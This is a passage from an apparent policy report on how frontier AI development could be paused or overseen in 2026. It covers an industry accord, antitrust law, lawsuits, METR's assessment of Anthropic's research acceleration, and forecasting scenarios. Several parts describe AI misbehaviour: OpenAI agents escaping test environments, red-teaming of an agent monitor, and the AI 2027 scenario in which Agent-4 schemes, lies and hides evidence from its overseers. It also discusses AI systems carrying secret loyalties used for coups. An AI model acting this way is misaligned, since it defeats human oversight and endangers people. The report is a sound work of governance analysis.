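According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the monitoring applies "during training and deployment", so it starts earlier than most government powers over AI. But the commitment sets no limit on the pace of development and gives nobody outside a company the right to stop a model. It is also unenforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said he might appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which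 he considered better than each company grading its own.

The signatories are unlikely to have jointly promised a slowdown, because not all of them wanted one. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

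### What they did alone

After the July attack, OpenAI paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments. It also paused work on its next model and paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Two days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave no date for resuming training. Its spokesman said it would train its most capable models again once it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

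On 30 November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up almost half of Anthropic's lead. The financial loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers. Its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones costs even less.

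Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments. The usual argument for doing so is that a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, who then build the dangerous system anyway. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

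The autumn's delays suggest that Gao's claim is too strong for short pauses, especially after an embarrassing accident. It is more convincing for long pauses, since a six-month halt would last twice as long as it takes to lose a three-month lead. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

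The February decision still matters after the November delay, because Anthropic's managers can end a delay they chose themselves. Outsiders could hold the company to a published commitment, at least by embarrassing it.

### Why competition law can block an agreed slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning without this weighing.

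Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat an agreed slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a good safety reason probably would not make it legal. The firm cites a close precedent, the 1978 Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

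If each laboratory decides for itself to delay a model until its monitoring works, there is no agreement to challenge. Laboratories can also fund safety research together while setting their own timetables, with much less legal risk. The risk is greatest if they promise each other not to train a more capable model before a certain date, but that promise is also the most likely to overcome their fear of stopping alone. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but Congress did not write it for companies agreeing to do less research.

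### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July but date most of it to 12 September, when Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

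The public evidence for an agreement looks weak. Endorsing an idea on social media is different from promising to act on it, and the July signatories were asking the government for help, which antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together. The private talks about pausing could be much more damaging to the companies if documents show that they exchanged promises. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement slowed the products, and OpenAI could answer that it paused because its own agents kept escaping.

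The court has not yet decided whether the companies broke the law. SpaceX's AI division tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling was procedural. Even a weak case may discourage further talks, because plaintiffs who win antitrust cases receive three times their losses.

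### Whether the government could grant an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start making AI safer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

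Antitrust officials have been sceptical of calls for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

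Kanter is probably right about most safety work, but his point does not settle whether companies may agree to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* examines a 2014 policy statement that officials often cite, in which the antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Two laboratories could use the statement to justify warning each other about a jailbreak, but it offers much less guidance on whether they may agree on when to train their next models.

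Even if the agencies promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue, as these four have. To prevent such suits, the companies would need an act of Congress or an agreement approved by the president under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", is unlikely to approve such an agreement. Congress could also require a slowdown itself, without any agreement among the companies. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it would also bind unwilling companies, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

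### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Smaller developers worry that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer of open-source AI tools, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best American ones. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar point about a slowdown arranged privately by the large laboratories, which already have the most computing power, money and customers.

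Bellamy is right about a freeze that stops everyone, but a limit that applies only at the frontier would have nearly the opposite effect. Assuming Bellamy's institute and the leaders now advance equally fast, the institute would close a six-month gap in about a year if it kept its pace and the leaders halved theirs. It would still have fewer customers and chips, but better models would help it get both.

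Newcomers that catch up also create a safety problem, because the limit would have to cover each one as it reached the frontier. The leaders would then influence the rules for their challengers, unless someone else wrote them. This is a good reason to prefer public rules over a private agreement, but it does little to justify letting the leaders continue at full speed.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

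On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Such an order would cover training and internal use as well as release, but other developers could continue.

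The nonprofits rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health, create a public nuisance and threaten other people's computer systems. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

A private plaintiff under Section 17200 must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible.

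Much of the evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Those statements concern AI's future in general, but a judge would have to decide whether a particular company's next model is likely to cause harm. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a model is more capable than the last one, when it may be better at biology and worse at chess.

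A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before certain training runs, seems more likely than a freeze. State officials have asked for such orders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight states sued OpenAI, asking courts to forbid it to develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Unlike the nonprofits, a state suing for the public does not usually have to prove that it lost money itself.

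The nonprofits' own case has barely begun. As of mid-November, the companies had not been ordered to suspend anything, according to the Tom's Guide article *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

### What employees can stop

Employees could halt a training run if enough of the people who run it refused to work. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can act together, when they got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, but the board decision they reversed had nothing directly to do with training. The 1,100 people who signed in July made no threat, and many of them were senior managers.

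Coxon's resignation affected public debate more than Anthropic's work. It added to the alarm that preceded Amodei's essay, although Pachocki and the July signatories had already raised the subject. The Associated Press reported that the companies used Coxon's post to advertise their own caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar worries and advised Coxon before the resignation, thinks the executives' talk of slowing down dissipates the political will to do something useful.

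If many safety-minded researchers left a company, it would lose scarce skills and its assurances about safety would be harder to believe. A few departures might backfire, because the remaining staff would on average care less about safety, and fewer people inside would be there to notice and report problems.

Researchers may have more influence when they choose an employer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice to fit in.

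Both kinds of influence depend on the company needing people. If AI doubled what each researcher could do, a company could lose half its researchers and still do as much work as before.

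## What outside evaluators could see of accelerating AI research, and how long a decision takes

A company's employees can watch AI speed up their own research, but regulators, judges and landlords usually can't. Their power to stop the work is of little use if they learn of a danger only after the next model is finished. The closest outside look so far came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and most of them concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

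### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, spending on AI agents, and data on how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that its staff met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

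Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and the interviews excluded especially sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. That check would have helped outsiders judge how much the company's safety promises required it to give up.

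Even so, METR learned things that nobody could have learned from product launches. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported. METR also learned when most employees got access to each model, which is the date that matters for a model that helps build its successor.

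### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR relied heavily on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

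METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some acceleration seems very likely, but the factor of two is a best guess, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The newer, unreleased models affected that guess by making a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

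METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so compute growth could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that estimate, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

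Most of that help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips to run them.

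METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because it had changed its mind several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve. In May, METR (2026) found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

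The second, 186-page report came out in mid-August. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. Anthropic's best tests had become too easy to show how much its models were still improving.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

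This difference mattered because the policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November, in an amendment to its share registration. Under the policy, an observed or expected speed-up is enough. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Observer reports that it had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before.

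If METR is right about the July models, the announcement came 118 days late. METR called it plausible but not proven that the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold. Either way, Anthropic decided for itself when the threshold applied, and investors learned of the decision during a share sale.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not. METR reviewed the report anyway as part of its wider assessment, though the trustees had passed up a way to learn whether they might need to use their power over the board.

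### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

A completion rate is a poor measure of how fast research is going. If those tasks were all of OpenAI's research, each took equally long, and the agents did their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%. Research would then run about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). In practice, researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results, which lowers the figure. Agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, which raises it.

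Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

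Kavukcuoglu may have meant gains too recent for the October figures, or used the term loosely for any AI help with research. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google has published no measurements that would settle it. METR's *Updates* lists no assessment of research acceleration at Google or OpenAI comparable to the one at Anthropic. An official comparing the three companies would have an outside estimate for Anthropic but only the companies' own descriptions for Google and OpenAI.

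### Who may publish, redact or delay

Evaluators get access by agreement with the company, and the agreement determines how much they can tell anyone else. The terms have varied a lot within a single year.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Publication | Redaction or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with several developers, February to March | Companies could not veto the industry-wide report | METR says the pilot was not designed for robust accountability |
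| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October | METR controlled its conclusions | Anthropic could redact anything not public |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced in October | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors embedded at OpenAI, announced in November | Assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

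METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the pilot improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some reports to companies for approval. Anthropic and OpenAI described the embedded arrangements in their own announcements, so outsiders will not learn how narrow the redactions are until the evaluators publish.

Anthropic used its redaction rights extensively on the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted for the autumn assessment. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence, but the public has to trust its judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

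Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason not to publish them, since a faster rival would make the danger worse, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government office that can handle secrets. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. Judging by Bonta's experience with OpenAI, a subpoena may produce little at first.

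METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it free use of their models, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules under which only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These rules protect secrets, but they also mean that very few people outside a company know enough to raise an alarm.

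An evaluator who finds a problem can't order anyone to fix it. In July, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this when it reported in October.

### What governments can find out

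The British and American governments have their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain started its institute as a task force in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Congress first funded the American centre, under an earlier name, with up to $10 million in 2024. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

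Lack of money is probably an easier problem to solve than lack of access. Both governments set up these bodies without legal power to demand a model, so they too depend on agreements with developers. President Trump's pre-release review is also voluntary. Testers who receive a finished model a few weeks before launch can learn whether it helps with cyberattacks, but they would need internal records like those METR saw to learn how fast the company's research is going.

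Governments also draw on the same small group of specialists. METR works with the British institute, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. This spreads expertise quickly, but all three governments could miss the same problem.

California comes closest to requiring reports on internal deployment. Its SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers don't have to tell the office when they start using a new model for research, or how much it speeds up the research. No federal law requires such a summary, and the EU's AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting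 them on the market.

### The cost of a delay when progress speeds up

If AI progress is *a* times as fast as before, a delay of *d* days allows as much progress as *a* × *d* days did before. METR's best guess for Anthropic is *a* = 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The table shows all three values.

| Delay | Actual days | *a* = 1.3 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review before a release | 30 | 39 | 60 | 90 |
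| Notice to end a SpaceX lease | 90 | 117 | 180 | 270 |
| From the August risk report's cut-off date to METR's published review | 113 | 147 | 226 | 339 |
| From the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 206 | 268 | 412 | 618 |

Delays can also add up. If officials learned of a danger after 113 days, studied it for 30 and then persuaded a landlord to give 90 days' notice, the developer would continue its work for 233 days. At twice its earlier pace, it would make 466 days' worth of progress in that time.

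The Commerce Department was much faster in June, when Anthropic's models went offline about a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to officials. Officials can evidently issue an order quickly, but in this case a company with its own researchers had warned them and could demonstrate a jailbreak. A gradual doubling in the pace of research can't be demonstrated in the same way, and METR took almost three months from starting work to publish an estimate of the speedup.

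The formula assumes that *a* stays constant. If *a* rose steadily from 2 to 4 during a 206-day delay, it would average 3, and the developer would make 618 days of progress instead of 412. A shortage of chips or good ideas could lower the figure. METR's estimate also comes from one company, so applying it to Google without better evidence would be a mistake.

A developer is not always free to continue during a delay, either. The Pentagon's exclusion was in force while the D.C. Circuit considered it, so the 206 days show how long a court can take, not how long officials waited to act. If a law required a judge's approval before any halt, as Anthropic's October draft did, a similar wait would come before the halt. An urgent request would probably be decided faster. Judge Lin took 23 days to temporarily block the Pentagon's measures, and a wait of that length would allow 46 days of progress at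 the earlier pace.

The formula is weakest as a measure of danger. METR's factor describes scores on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and 412 days of progress on such tasks might bring no dangerous ability. A model might also gain a dangerous ability in a single training run, in which case even a short delay would be too long.

If the pace of AI progress doubles, officials would have to cut a 30-day review to 15 days to allow the same amount of progress during it. They could save more time before the review starts, because evaluators who already work inside a company, with current data and permission to warn a regulator, would not need eleven weeks to find out what is happening there.

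## What scenarios of rapid AI progress assume about governments

Evaluators inside a company could warn officials sooner that its research was accelerating, but officials might ignore the warning or decide to help the company go faster. No government has yet faced AI progress much faster than today's, so the most detailed guesses about how one would behave come from scenarios, which are stories about how AI might develop over the next few years. Two of the best known, *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), appeared early enough to compare with what governments did in 2026.

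### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (chapter IV, *The Project*) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to notice the danger late and to take it seriously once leading scientists agreed that AGI was close and someone demonstrated a frightening capability, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself. Finding Chinese spies inside the laboratories might also persuade them.

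One of his models is the Manhattan Project. Einstein wrote to the president about atomic weapons in 1939, but officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. The other is Covid. Most Americans dismissed the threat at first, but within a few weeks the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars.

Aschenbrenner did not think the government would need to own the AI companies. They might work under defence contracts, as Boeing does, or "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). In his scenario, Congress would pay for the chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

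Under such a project, the government could stop a training run because it would control the runs itself. Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders considering a three-month delay because their safety measurements look ambiguous, then hearing that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for decisions like this. But he also wants the project to beat China, so the people with the power to delay a training run would have a strong reason not to. He admits he is not confident they would be competent.

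Aschenbrenner says he is predicting this, not recommending it. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. One reason to worry about this is that in late 2024, a few months after his essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. But according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), people in Silicon Valley had been discussing the idea for years, so he may have spread it more than he created it.

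### A committee that votes six to four

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It draws on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play through a crisis in assigned roles. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about AI. Such exercises can reveal pressures that a writer would miss, but they are weak evidence of what real officials would choose.

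In the story, officials depend on OpenBrain for information. The company shows them an unreleased model in February 2027 because it thinks the executive branch is practically the only body that could stop it. A staffer writes a memo with options ranging from doing nothing to nationalisation. The president listens to advisers from the technology industry and settles for tighter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. Britain's AI testing institute learns nothing, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only released models.

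As long as AI makes research only two or three times faster, people in government can dismiss it as the equivalent of good personal assistants. By August it makes research 25 times faster, and they can no longer dismiss it. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks managers to stop using the model. They hesitate because a Chinese rival is two months behind.

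The public finds out in October, when a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends OpenBrain's contract to create an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but gives up after employees protest.

*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a result that would require two members to change sides from the first vote, and people keep control.

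The committee in the slowdown ending acts before it has proof. Pushed by public pressure and its own fears, it cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which convinces the company to shut the model down. A law that required proof of imminent danger before any restriction, like Anthropic's October draft, would have stopped the committee from cutting off the memory, and that step produced the proof. This is fiction, so it does not show that early restrictions work, but it illustrates how a high standard of evidence could fail.

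The president also uses the Defense Production Act, the emergency law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies. OpenBrain, the leading developer, buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. This works only because the five companies' leaders agree to join the merged project and not to sue. AI 2027 says that without their cooperation it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

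### What the authors changed later

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added notes to the scenario about its dates. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, makes a larger change to the government's role. It presents a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In it, the US government realises in the late 2020s, after several shocks, that it cannot control events while the race continues, and the president proposes joint regulation to China.

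*AI 2040* deliberately assumes that America makes only good decisions, as Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Other countries behave as they normally might. The assumption is reasonable for a plan, but it means the scenario is no evidence that a president would act so well. The story allows for one disappointment, when Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, according to the trade blog SmarterX.

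One commenter objected that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. If voters in 2028 feared both AI and the people who sell it, candidates might compete to offer the most drastic solution. The authors' plan needs a government that can make the companies obey. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post about the plan, argues that full openness about AI research would require strong-arming the world's most powerful companies.

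### Whether a company could outgrow the state

In another post, the author of Planned Obsolescence argues that a government might lose the ability to do that. The argument has five steps:

1. People will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Developers already rely on it to find and fix software flaws fast enough, and armies and police forces may come to depend on it too.
2. Today the leading companies are only a few months apart, so customers have several suppliers to choose from.
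3. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of the same number of months becomes a much larger difference in capability.
4. The leader's AI may then become so powerful that neither rival AI systems nor human institutions can defend against it.
5. The company could sell its AI to a government that would then depend on it, or keep the AI for itself and develop weapons.

The third step is mostly arithmetic. A three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace if research goes twice as fast, and two and a half years if it goes ten times as fast. The gap would be smaller if the rival stole the leader's weights or hired its researchers.

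The fourth step is much less certain. An AI that designs excellent weapons still needs factories to build them, and police can reach its data centres and cut the power. Even in *AI 2027*, a vastly superhuman AI avoids an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. The step is more convincing if the AI relies on cyberattacks, which need no factories, or if officials have already handed important military systems to the company's AI.

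The June export order shows that the government is still much stronger than any AI company. But some agencies already depend on these companies to a degree. President Trump gave those agencies up to six months to stop using Claude, and they could presumably have stopped sooner if they did not rely on it.

Keeping several companies at the same level would give the government alternatives. Planned Obsolescence points out that this conflicts with safety, because a company in a close race has less time to check its models. Keeping the companies level would also be hard to arrange.

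### When the government is the danger

Aschenbrenner also feared that an AI company's chief executive could use superintelligent AI to overthrow the US government, and this was one of his main reasons for wanting a government project. He trusted constitutional checks that had lasted for centuries, including generals who refuse illegal orders, more than the governance of AI companies, which he said had collapsed the first time anyone tested it.

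*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why the old checks on power might fail. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and any of those people can refuse. If AI systems did this work, one person might not need anyone's cooperation. Even if the generals Aschenbrenner relies on refused an illegal order, the AI systems under them might obey it.

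Forethought describes three ways this could happen:

- A leader could openly replace people with AI that obeys that leader. During a military crisis, for instance, officials might rush to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first.
- Someone could hide a loyalty in an AI system. A chief executive could have one generation of AI build the same secret loyalty into the next.
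- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons.

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. It therefore wants governments to avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

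In Tsebelis's terms, each additional person or body that has to agree makes both a coup and a halt harder to order. A law could reduce the conflict between preventing a coup and being able to halt AI by letting one agency order a short halt, but requiring several bodies to agree before anyone deploys AI in the army or changes whom it obeys. The halt would have to apply to every frontier developer, including any government project, or a president could use it to stop a favoured developer's competitors.

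Forethought also advised developers to write rules against coups into their contracts with governments. Anthropic's two limits on military use were similar, and the Pentagon excluded the company for keeping them. A company can still impose such limits, but it now risks losing the Pentagon as a customer, so they offer less protection than they seemed to in 2025.

### Influence without ownership

A government could also gain control of AI companies gradually, without owning or merging them. It could station officials inside them, decide which customers they may serve, or require approval for large training runs. It could also appoint executives, as the US government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

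A government that can get the security measures it wants through contracts and rules has little reason to take on the cost and lawsuits of nationalisation. Anthropic alone would cost well over $1 trillion to buy. Google's AI research is closely tied to the rest of its business, and many American officials credit competition between private companies for the country's lead in AI.

Participants in the forecasting study *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* also considered cooperation more likely than force. They estimated how a US government project might produce the first AIR-10, the study's term for a powerful type of AI.

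| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Government hires one private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| Government legally compels a company | 3% |

These add up to 34%, of which nationalisation and legal compulsion make up only 7 percentage points. If the government did lead the project, participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

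Gradual government control is a poor way to halt a developer, because each agency uses its own power for its own purpose and nobody has to decide whether a dangerous training run should continue. In June, for instance, the Commerce Department dealt with foreigners' access to two models while Anthropic's research continued.

### Which checks a national project would keep

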